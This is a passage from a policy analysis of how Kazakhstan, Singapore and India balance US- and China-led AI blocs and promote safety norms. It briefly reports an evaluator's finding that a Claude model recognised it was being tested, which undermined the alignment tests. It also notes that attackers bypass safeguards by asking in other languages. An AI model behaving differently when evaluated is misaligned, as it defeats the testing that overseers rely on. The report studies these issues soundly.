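Kazakhstan's other minerals may matter more to chipmakers. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan makes beryllium, tantalum and niobium products as well as nuclear fuel pellets. The mining company Eurasian Resources Group plans to produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips. Martina writes that China has a near-monopoly on some critical minerals and used it as leverage in the tariff war that began in 2025, so even a small second source has value. The government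 also wants to refine more of the country's minerals at home and eventually make components for batteries and semiconductors.

In return, Kazakhstan hopes for data centres. The Associated Press reports that earlier in 2026 the government signed an investment deal for a "data center valley", worth up to $10 billion and involving Nvidia. If one gigawatt costs $30 billion, as in the Emirati project, $10 billion would pay for about a third of a gigawatt, close to the size of the campus planned on Batam in Indonesia. However, Kazakhstan still needs an export licence for advanced chips, which neither the deal nor joining Pax Silica provides.

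China's contribution is already easier to see. Local officials put Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan at a record $2.8 billion in 2025, across all industries. According to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026), an opinion article in The Astana Times, Kazakhstan launched its national language model, AlemLLM, in partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI. The country's teachers use OpenAI's products under a national licence. Kazakhstan thus draws on both countries for the AI models it uses daily, while its plans for large-scale compute depend on American chips.

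Using Chinese models also carries some risk. According to Martina, Beijing is considering restricting overseas access to some leading ones, so Kazakhstan might one day have to ask Beijing for new models, much as it asks Washington for chips.

### The State Department's draft letter

On August 14, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. In it, the department urges governments to "choose deliberately" and warns, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It describes Pax Silica membership as a commitment that a country cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft does not name China or WAICO.

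A literal reading of that wording leaves Kazakhstan a defence. WAICO deals mainly with governance and training and Pax Silica with supply chains, so the two overlap little. Little in WAICO's membership terms could conflict with a supply-chain partnership, either. The Times of Central Asia similarly argues that the important questions are what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO and whether this affects particular Pax Silica projects. But an American official, speaking anonymously to Martina, said the letter was meant to tell countries "you can't have it both ways".

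The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". Alekeyev wrote on November 9 that the department had still not sent the letter. But it had already made much of the argument in public, telling the Associated Press in October that countries cannot be trusted partners while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI.

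The objection in the draft is to membership in WAICO, while in the public October statement it is to engaging "substantively". Under the public wording, Kazakhstan could perhaps keep its seat if it did little there. The State Department may have chosen the word for that reason, or to keep its own options open.

China's embassy in Washington responded to the August report by accusing the United States of politicising technology, and in October it added that AI "should not be owned by major countries". *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese observers who called the American effort a futile gamble. Beijing has not publicly asked Kazakhstan to leave Pax Silica. It has little to lose by accepting partners that also join the American bloc while it is still building the kind of coalition Washington already has.

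Kazakhstan's government did not respond publicly to the letter, but it kept working with China. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that on August 18 the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to build a joint AI platform for research. Eurasianet treats this as a sign of defiance, though the academies had probably begun negotiating before the leak. Uzbekistan, which belongs only to WAICO, was more explicit. Bobur Khodjaev, a presidential aide, said that American companies had the best chips and models, that China had much cheaper open models, and that his country wanted both.

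A reasonable argument for the American position is that a Pax Silica member with close ties to Beijing could pass on sensitive technology and investment plans that other members share with it, and the others would share less as a result. But Kazakhstan mainly contributes minerals, which involve fewer secrets than chip designs do. Expelling it would also remove a supplier that the coalition recruited to reduce dependence on China. Ian Bremmer, in GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), adds that many governments already worry about relying on the United States and may not want to commit to policies that could end with Trump's presidency. The June cut-off of Anthropic's models had just given them a new reason to worry.

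As of early December 2026, Kazakhstan is not known to have left or lost its place in either body. Washington may not need to expel it, because the chip licence gives BIS more control over the data-centre plans than membership of a non-binding coalition does. BIS can approve the chips in small batches, as it did for G42, while it watches what Kazakhstan does in Shanghai.

### What the two blocs mean for the race

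Joining both blocs has had little effect on the race so far. Even if developers spent the full $10 billion, that would be less than 2 percent of what five American companies are likely to spend in 2026 alone. Kazakhstan's cheap electricity could help American developers add compute, but only if they had spare chips.

The case only weakly supports the idea that hedging countries set off a bidding war. Both powers were investing in Kazakhstan, but neither is known to have raised its offer because of the other. The United States responded to the second membership with a threat, as it had with Malaysia, while China responded with more of the cooperation it was already offering.

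The exclusivity condition could have a larger effect than Kazakhstan itself. The two bodies have about 60 signatories between them, and Kazakhstan is the only one known to have joined both. A letter to 35 governments would therefore force Kazakhstan to leave one body and warn the other 34 governments against joining the other. According to Martina, the aim is to deny China resources for building the most advanced AI. If that worked, it might widen the American lead, which would make the race safer in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

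It would also raise the stakes, because the leader would gain customers, minerals and building sites that its rival could not easily win back. In Roussel and colleagues' model, higher stakes make a mutual pause harder to sustain. The effect is probably modest while Pax Silica remains non-binding and its members are free to download Chinese models.

### The White House accord

Kazakhstan has also tried to influence AI rules, most interestingly by using an American text. On September 29, 2026, the heads of leading AI companies agreed to voluntary safety standards at a White House meeting with President Trump. Alekeyev names six signatories (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) and calls the result the "Washington Model".

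*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) outlined the accord that day. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, said that companies would review their own risks and controls, look for faults in their systems and bring in external auditors. The Speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, described the text as a statement of principles. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". The accord's scope and enforcement were unclear because nobody had yet released the full details.

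Five of the six signatories had already promised in Seoul in 2024 to assess the risks of their frontier models. The outside audit could be the most valuable part of the accord, because a company that judges its own models can always decide that they are safe enough. The audit's value depends on details such as who chooses the auditor, whether the auditor sees a model before release, and what happens after a bad report. If companies pick their own auditors and keep the results private, the accord would add little to what several of them already do.

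The text's American origin matters for norm carrying. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that Trump signed it along with the executives, so a third state that promoted it would have to persuade only Beijing of its merits. A broker usually has to persuade both governments, though Washington is probably the easier of the two.

### What Tokayev proposed

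President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev had set out his own ideas in Shanghai on July 17, the day after Madiyev signed the WAICO agreement. The official account, the President of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), mixes safety with promotion of Kazakhstan as a place to invest. The proposals closest to safety were:

- common standards for testing and certifying AI systems
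- safeguards against malicious uses such as cyberattacks, deepfakes and fraud
- a permanent platform where experts would work on AI regulation, standards and ethics
- greater compatibility between national rules.

He also warned that AI was advancing faster than anyone's ability to evaluate and govern it. He offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana and its regional office for Central Asia, and proposed a "Digital Bridge" with China to speed up online trade.

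Common testing standards are the most promising of these ideas. A certificate is useful only if it is accepted outside the country that issued it, and there is currently no test whose results both American and Chinese developers would recognise. But Tokayev did not specify which dangers the tests should cover or what should happen to a model that failed. His description would fit a standard for checking a hospital chatbot's accuracy just as well as one for checking whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

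According to Alekeyev, Tokayev made a proposal about the Washington Model on October 2, three days after the White House signing. Alekeyev links the proposal to Kazakhstan's plan to promote an international AI initiative at the G20 summit. The G20 is a sensible choice because it includes both the United States and China, but Kazakhstan is not a member and needs one of the large economies to adopt the idea. The 2025 APEC statement suggests that any G20 agreement might require little of its members, since South Korea got both powers to agree to that statement only after the members had settled for a text that required very little.

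On November 6, Tokayev and King Abdullah II of Jordan hosted a meeting on the security risks of AI. It was the first held in Central Asia as part of the Aqaba Process, a series of security talks that the king began, and Kazakhstan used it to present its agenda to the region's leaders. Neither Jordan nor any Central Asian country has a frontier AI developer, so the meeting is more likely to help these governments deal with deepfakes or terrorists' use of AI than to restrain frontier developers.

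### Has Kazakhstan carried a norm?

Kazakhstan fails the first of the three tests because the two sides have not accepted the same obligation. American companies have promised internal reviews and outside audits. China has agreed in WAICO to promote trustworthy AI and coordinate standards, but an outsider could hardly tell if it broke those commitments. No Chinese developer is known to have signed the White House accord, and the accord's nickname is unlikely to win it support in Beijing.

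Kazakhstan has not been a channel for much, either. It did not draft the accord, and when Tokayev expressed a wish for common standards, the WAICO agreement already contained a matching function. Kazakhstan's offer to host WAICO's first meeting shows that it wants to be a channel, but is weak evidence that it is one. If the accord leads an American company to delay a model after a bad audit, the credit will belong to the company, its auditor and perhaps the White House, rather than to Kazakhstan.

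WAICO and the accord are both only months old, but the way Kazakhstan has divided its diplomacy makes it less likely to carry a norm from one bloc to the other. Alekeyev observes that Kazakhstan offers Washington norms and a place to promote them, and offers Beijing an institutional presence. Keeping the two apart makes sense for a country that wants to annoy neither power. To carry a norm across, though, the country would have to take the American promise of outside audits into the Chinese-led body and ask members to adopt it.

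### What a state without frontier developers can offer

Kazakhstan's nuclear history gives some grounds for optimism. Since 2019, the Ulba plant has housed a reserve of low-enriched uranium that belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency, for countries whose normal supply fails. Kazakhstan provided a secure site that the major powers found acceptable, and the agency set the terms. Kazakhstan did not need nuclear weapons or a large reactor industry to host the reserve.

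A comparable service for AI might be a site where auditors from several countries test models or keep records of large training runs. But uranium is much the same whoever mined it, and a country can store some in a warehouse without revealing how its reactors work, whereas a developer that handed over a frontier model's weights would be giving away the product itself. Auditors could test a model over the internet without the weights, but then basing the site in Kazakhstan would add little, and the value would lie in the auditors' skill. Tran's brokers need technical capacity as well as acceptable politics. Kazakhstan has a national supercomputer and a language model built with foreign help, but it is still far from being able to check the claims of OpenAI or DeepSeek.

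Kazakhstan has some power as a customer. Its AI law makes the owners of AI systems responsible for labelling synthetic content, and Alekeyev notes that the government must negotiate this with the American companies whose tools people use most. If the government enforced the same rule on Chinese systems, developers from both countries would be following one common rule in one market. However, labelling does little to reduce the most serious risks, and China already requires it at home. Kazakhstan's market of about 21 million people is also too small to change how anyone trains a frontier model.

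Membership of WAICO could be more useful than any of this. Kazakhstan can propose that the Council's first work on standards define an outside audit, covering who may carry one out, what access they need and which dangerous capabilities they must test for. If the definition resembled what American companies accept under the White House accord, auditors on each side would be doing the same job, even if neither side let the other's auditors in. Kazakhstan could hire the expertise to write a good definition, and China would have some reason to listen to a founding member whose president praised Xi warmly.

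Washington's condition would penalise the kind of work through which Kazakhstan might bring an American safety practice to China. Under the State Department's October wording, a Pax Silica member that sits quietly in WAICO may escape trouble, but one that helps to write WAICO's standards is engaging substantively by any definition. American officials could fix this by exempting work on safety testing. They would give up little and gain a friendly voice in an organisation they have no plans to join.

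## Singapore: Chinese models, American partners and shared safety research

Singapore was one of the seven founding signatories of the US-led Pax Silica, but in September 2026 it was still considering an invitation to join China's WAICO. Kazakhstan, by contrast, joined both blocs within three weeks. Singapore's closest links with China are in technology and science. A government-funded programme builds language models on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore has twice brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on which AI safety research is most urgent.

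### Ties to both powers at each layer

| Layer | Ties to the United States | Ties to China |
|---|---|---|
| Help with training the national models | Google Cloud | Alibaba Cloud |
| Base models | Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama | Alibaba's Qwen |
| Institutions | Member of Pax Silica | Invited to join WAICO |
| Regular government talks | Cyber Dialogue | Digital Policy Dialogue |

The government avoids presenting the two blocs as alternatives. When Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration, its digital ministry noted that the text was non-binding (MDDI, 2025). In January, the ministry told Parliament that the appeal was cooperation in industries such as advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure (MDDI, 2026). When a member of parliament asked in September how Singapore positioned itself between Pax Silica and WAICO, the ministry replied that it judges each initiative by its aims and its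 fit with existing ties, and that one-to-one comparisons are "less meaningful" (MDDI, 2026).

This is the strategy of delay that Tran describes. By waiting, Singapore loses some influence, because WAICO's first members will write its early rules. But it also stays out of Kazakhstan's dispute with the State Department.

Joining Pax Silica has not protected Singapore's chip supply. Eleven months after it joined, Singapore was among the five countries that Washington singled out for chip licences. Ng Chee Khern wrote in The Straits Times' *What the great powers demand of Singapore* (2026), "The rule is aimed at China, but it falls on us."

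Singaporean companies have kept moving closer to American suppliers. Xinhua's *Singapore-based Sea Ltd. expands AI partnership with OpenAI across Southeast Asia, Brazil* (2026) reports that Sea, which owns the online marketplace Shopee, announced the expanded partnership on June 22. Ten days earlier, Washington had barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. Sea and OpenAI had probably been negotiating since before the ban, but they still went ahead with the deal after it.

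### SEA-LION and its change of base model

The national research programme AI Singapore develops SEA-LION, a family of open language models for South-East Asia. Tan (2025) said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* that it was not a frontier model competing on global leaderboards. SEA-LION shares a budget of S$70 million (a little over US$50 million) with a second family of models. AI Singapore keeps costs down by further training an existing open-weight model on the region's languages.

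In November 2025, TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025) reported that SEA-LION had moved from Meta's models to Qwen. Alibaba Cloud, the supplier, gives the fullest explanation of the switch in *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025). Alibaba had trained the base model, Qwen3-32B, on 36 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in 119 languages and dialects. It had also added translation exercises to help the model follow the mix of English and local languages that many people in the region speak. A compressed version, which uses four bits for each of its 32 billion parameters, is about 16 gigabytes and can run on a good laptop.

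AI Singapore then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens of South-East Asian text, about 0.3 percent of the amount Alibaba had used, so most of the model's general ability comes from Alibaba. The retrained model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a benchmark for the region's languages. Alibaba Cloud gave the rank but no scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear. AI Singapore also publishes the SEA-HELM test data, which makes the ranking weaker evidence than an outside test.

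AI Singapore builds SEA-LION on both American and Chinese models, so calling its adoption of Qwen a "switch" overstates the change. According to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, the same generation of SEA-LION has a version built on Google's Gemma 3, which the team chose partly because it can process images and long documents. GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* lists four foundations (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and the Swiss model Apertus) and quotes AI Singapore's Mark Pereira on expanding this "multi-architectural strategy". Team member Montalan (2026) announced the May 2026 release of version 4.5, built on Qwen 3.6 27B and on Gemma 4 E2B. The Gemma model is much smaller, so the programme's most capable recent model is built on a Chinese one.

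This hedge is well designed. AI Singapore's own contributions, the regional data and the tests, work with any base model, so it could replace a supplier fairly easily. However, the hedge does not extend to hardware. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, AI Singapore's documentation for the Qwen version, reports the model's speed on only two chips, both made by Nvidia.

The same document includes a warning that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and that AI Singapore did not test it against users trying to get around its limits. Users have to add their own safeguards. The warning is awkward for a country that wants to lead on AI safety, even though AI Singapore offers a separate filter, SEA-Guard. The filter addresses a weakness in foreign models. Pereira says developers do most of their safety training in English, so an attacker can often get a harmful answer by asking in another language.

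### Alibaba's closed flagship

In November 2026, Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* (2026) links this decision and similar ones by other Chinese developers to a government proposal to ban exports of AI with offensive cyber capabilities.

AI Singapore probably doesn't need the flagship as a base for SEA-LION. In early December, Alibaba was still publishing the weights of smaller Qwen models, including one with 35 billion parameters, which is close to the size AI Singapore uses. Finding a larger model to learn from is harder. AI Singapore trained version 4.5 by distillation from a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. In distillation, the small model learns to match the probabilities that the large model assigns to every possible next fragment of text. A developer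 normally needs the large model's weights to do this, because an online service returns little more than the text. If Alibaba keeps its best models closed, AI Singapore will have to distill from an older Qwen model or from another company's large open model.

### The 2025 Consensus

On April 26, 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss a draft agenda for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) is the published result. Of the eight experts who planned it, three worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two at the Canadian institute Mila and one in Singapore. Staff of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency, helped coordinate the writing.

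Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026, which led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The lists of contributors show how participation changed.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 11 | 13 |
| American developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
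| Chinese AI companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| Chinese research bodies (main ones) | Tsinghua, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of AI | Tsinghua, Fudan, Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
| National AI safety institutes | Britain, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | Britain, Japan, South Korea |

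The arrival of Chinese companies is the most important change, because companies decide what to test and release. But DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are missing from both lists. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology belongs to the industry ministry, so the Chinese state was represented fairly directly in 2026. Neither list includes a US federal agency.

The 2025 agenda has three parts. The first, risk assessment, involves measuring how much harm a system could do, for example by testing whether it would help someone carry out a cyberattack. This part includes secure facilities where outside auditors can examine a model without being able to steal it. The second, building trustworthy systems, covers specifying what a system should do, designing it to do that, and verifying that it does. The third, control, begins after deployment, when operators monitor the system and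 step in if it misbehaves.

By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had concluded from the growing number of incidents that prevention was not enough. They added a fourth area, societal resilience, which includes faster repair of software flaws and better responses to incidents. They also gave more attention to open-weight models, which they estimate are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. They recommend that developers retrain such a model for harmful purposes before releasing it, to find out what a criminal could do with it. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, including giving an agent only the access its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it.

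### Which safety research rivals can share

Both editions argue that some safety research is an "area of mutual interest". An accident with one company's AI can hurt people anywhere and turn the public against every company's products. Many safety advances also give their inventor little competitive advantage, so rivals can share these advances out of self-interest, as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. Song and colleagues suggest starting with thresholds for unacceptable risk and some methods for evaluating risks and verifying claims.

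The comparison with aircraft makers is too optimistic. Boeing and Airbus both answer to regulators who can ground their planes, and official investigators publish their crash findings. AI developers in the United States and China have no common regulator, and their governments see each other as military rivals.

A more serious objection is that research which makes models more reliable also makes them more useful, and so more competitive. Bengio and colleagues partly concede this. They describe doubts about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to using AI agents, so progress would be "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". For example, a company that learns to protect its agents from hidden instructions on web pages makes them safer and can also sell them to banks.

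The race model of Armstrong and colleagues helps show when sharing research is still worthwhile. A leader that is ahead by Δ can maintain a safety level of Δ/e, where e is enmity. Suppose shared research makes precautions slow teams less, so that a safety level of s slows each team by λs instead of s, with λ below 1. To overtake a leader at safety level s, the second team now has to cut its own level to just under s − Δ/λ, and the leader can maintain Δ/(λe). But if the research also helps the second team catch up by k, the leader can maintain only (Δ − k)/(λe).

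In the earlier example, with full enmity and a lead of 0.5, the risk of disaster was 50 percent. If sharing halves the burden of precautions (λ = 0.5), the risk changes as follows.

| How far the research helps the second team catch up | Remaining lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% |

Sharing therefore reduces the risk if it gives away less than half of the lead. The numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that rivals can tolerate some competitive side effects if the research makes safety much easier to achieve. The model leaves out the danger that more reliable AI might attract more investment and speed up development on both sides.

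Risk thresholds and filters that remove child abuse images from training data are the easier things to justify sharing, because they do little to help a rival catch up. Work on making agents reliable is the hardest to justify, because it would help a rival most. Tests of dangerous capabilities raise a different problem, since a demanding test of whether a model can attack a power grid has to contain a lot of information about how to do it. Researchers could share the test's results and general method while keeping the questions secret.

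### Testing compared with political pledges

Technical testing has some advantages over pledges when two governments distrust each other. Each government has to take the other's pledges about future conduct on trust, but anyone with access to an existing model can check a test result by repeating the test. Access is easy for the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish and harder for closed American ones.

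Testing also requires less from governments. The contributors to the 2025 Consensus spoke for themselves, so a Tsinghua professor and an OpenAI researcher could endorse the same agenda without committing Beijing or Washington to anything. A meeting about measurement methods is more likely than a summit declaration to avoid the political attention that Leicht sees as an obstacle to international rules.

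Two laboratories can get different results from the same model if one gives it better tools or more attempts. Bengio and colleagues therefore want testers to record the system's version, its environment, the exact task, how they tried to bring out its abilities and what counted as success. Chinese and American testers could follow such a procedure without agreeing on anything else. Tran's idea of a third state that certifies AI depends on a similar procedure.

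Singapore has tried joint testing on a modest scale. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes a November 2024 exercise run by IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence. More than 50 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries tried to get four models to produce cultural stereotypes in English and other languages. The models were Claude, Llama, SEA-LION and Aya, which is made by the Canadian company Cohere, so the exercise did not compare American models with Chinese ones. The organisers planned to turn the results into benchmarks and automated tests. Stereotypes were also a fairly easy subject for joint testing, because the test questions revealed no secrets.

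At a session in New Delhi in February 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, explained why such work takes time by describing the research needed to decide how far other aircraft should stay behind an Airbus A380, whose wake can endanger them (Digital Watch, *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 2026). She wanted better practical tools for testing AI as well as new research priorities.

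Unlike aircraft, some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Bengio and colleagues cite the testing company Apollo Research, which found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests could not give reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. If testers in both countries adopted the same flawed test, both might be reassured by unreliable results.

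### Has the work changed what developers do?

Singapore does better than South Korea or Kazakhstan on the second of the three tests, whether the hedging state was the channel. It organised both meetings, and its officials helped to write the texts and sat on the 2026 steering committee. The 2025 draft drew mainly on existing work, including the International AI Safety Report and the published priorities of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so Singapore was not the only channel. But it got American and Chinese researchers to discuss that work and put their names to a common version.

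The Consensus fails the first test because it contains no obligations. The 2026 edition describes itself as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". Singapore seems to want something firmer. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution to manage AI risks, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Neither the United States nor China is known to have accepted the proposal.

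On the third test, no American or Chinese developer is known to have changed a practice because of the Consensus. The most likely to have done so are the Chinese companies that recently tried to limit hackers' use of their models. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. In August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3. These steps resemble what the 2026 Consensus recommends for cyber risks and open-weight models. Alibaba withheld its flagship's weights, and it had sent a contributor to the May meeting.

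The Chinese government is a much more likely cause. The Business Times reports that the changes followed a series of official signals about AI risks, including the proposed export ban. Tencent and Moonshot are not on the Consensus's list of contributors, and Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons for withholding its best model. American developers had already been restricting their most cyber-capable models for months. Fear of the same attacks may be enough to explain why companies in both countries have become more restrictive without any known agreement or broker.

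Singapore could use SEA-LION to try out a common safety standard for American and Chinese developers. AI Singapore builds SEA-LION on models from both Google and Alibaba, so it could run the same safety tests on each company's model before choosing a base, and publish the results. It would not need permission from either government to test models whose weights are public. Neither company would lose much if its model did badly, because Singapore is a small customer.

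## India: the 2026 New Delhi summit and what both powers would sign

American and Chinese researchers contributed to the Singapore Consensus, but it committed neither government to anything. India got both governments to endorse a declaration at the AI Impact Summit, which it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. That declaration does not contain the word "safety". A year earlier, the United States had refused to sign the declaration that China signed in Paris.

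### A hedge without Chinese technology

India has been moving closer to its American suppliers. It joined Pax Silica on the sidelines of the summit, as Nolan reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Microsoft had already committed $17.5 billion to the country in 2025. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Carnegie India, also mentions a $15 billion Google AI hub in Visakhapatnam and a 1 GW data centre that Tata Consultancy Services plans with OpenAI.

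Indian conglomerates have promised far more, with Reliance pledging $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. Together these pledges exceed the $200 billion that India's electronics minister expected within two years, but they cover much longer periods, so much of the money will probably arrive later than he suggested, if it arrives at all. Singh and colleagues also warn that most of India's data centres are in cities short of water, and that the grid loses about 17 percent of the power generated.

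India is much warier of China than Malaysia or Kazakhstan is. In June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly clash on their disputed Himalayan border. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps within weeks, and the next year it left Huawei out of its 5G trials. Relations improved after a border agreement in October 2024, but India still treats Chinese technology as a security risk.

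India nevertheless belongs to BRICS with China and Russia, chairs the group in 2026, and presents itself as a voice for developing countries. In July 2025, it joined other BRICS leaders in calling for the United Nations to lead on AI governance, a role the United States opposes giving it. India is not known to have joined WAICO, although Brazil, Russia and South Africa did.

India therefore hedges mainly through institutions. A state that seeks Chinese technology has to give something up when Washington attaches an exclusivity condition. G42 had to remove equipment, and Malaysia stands to lose tenants. India had already shut out much of that technology for its own reasons, so it gave up little by joining Pax Silica. Its main exposure is to the United States, but it can fall back on its own companies, its huge home market and its standing among developing countries. Its ministries can also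 still download a Chinese model in an emergency.

This insurance is weak in hardware. The government wants 100,000 AI processors under its national programme by the end of 2026, far fewer than the 170,000 planned for one campus on Batam in Indonesia. Singh and colleagues suggest that India would gain more from taking on a bottleneck step in the supply chain, such as packaging and testing processors, than from trying to make everything itself.

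At the summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, urged countries to build their own capabilities on top of American technology. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, replied in effect that every government needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Less than four months later, Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. The ban applied to India despite its membership of Pax Silica.

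### What the declaration contains

Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives the text and lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), as early endorsers. The countries include the United States, China, Russia and Britain. The count by India's IT ministry rose from 88 countries and organisations on February 21 to 91 three days later, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Singh and colleagues put the eventual total at 92 countries, the EU and IFAD.

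The declaration covers seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency, scientific research and access to computing. For most of them, the signatories only "take note of" or "recognize" a project that countries can choose to join. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the words "risk" or "frontier".

The signatories come closest to addressing frontier dangers in a passage on "secure and trusted AI". They agree that it remains important to better understand AI's "potential security aspects" and recognise the importance of voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and suitable policy. They do not name any danger or ask anyone to test a model.

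The Trusted AI Commons, a planned shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice, could still prove useful for safety. It is probably the successor to the "AI Safety Commons", which Singh and colleagues say a summit working group had proposed for testing AI in developing countries. If the collection came to include tests for dangerous capabilities, a regulator in Nairobi could run them on American and Chinese open-weight models without asking either government. The regulator would still need computing power and skilled staff, which the declaration does not provide.

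Thirteen companies separately signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names eleven of the signatories, none of them Chinese. Six are American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), four are Indian and one is Canadian (Cohere).

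*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak et al., 2026) describes the promise on languages as the first of its kind. The promise has some relevance to safety because safeguards are often weaker outside English. But a company could keep it by checking only how well its model answers farming questions in Tamil. The Seoul company commitments were far more demanding, since they called for developers to abandon a model whose risks they could not control.

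### From Bletchley to New Delhi

This table compares the main government texts from the four summits. The last column gives Singh and colleagues' count of references to safety, which leaves out the Seoul ministers' statement.

| Text | Signatories | United States | China | India | References to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | 15 |
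| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | No | 14 |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 92 countries, the EU and IFAD | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists the original participants: the United States, China, India, Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the UAE.

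In Seoul, the leaders of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed the declaration (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The ministers who signed the next day represented nearly the same countries as at Bletchley, except that Brazil, China and Ireland were missing and Mexico and New Zealand were new. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign the agreement (MLex, *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit*, 2024).

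The Paris list, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with the statement, includes most of the EU, Brazil, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Thailand. The United States and Britain refused to sign. India, Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE signed in all four cities. We would expect this of states that want to offend nobody, and it makes their signatures a poor guide to how much they care about any particular wording.

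The wording itself changed a great deal.

| Text | What governments said about frontier AI | What they asked for or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | It could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", by accident or design | Safety testing by developers, and openness about how they handle dangerous capabilities |
| Seoul ministers | It might help to make chemical or biological weapons, or escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself | Agreed thresholds for severe risk, with proposals ready before Paris |
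| Paris | Nothing specific, though they praised the work of the earlier summits | Continued work on risks to information integrity |
| New Delhi | Its "potential security aspects" deserve more study | Voluntary measures and suitable policy |

Only the Seoul ministers set themselves a task with a deadline. The Paris statement does not mention the thresholds they had planned to work on.

### Did India reframe safety or remove it?

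Singh and colleagues believe India balanced opposing approaches by linking public trust to the benefits of AI, and so won over the two governments that had rejected the Paris text. In effect, they credit India with what Tran calls recasting a debate.

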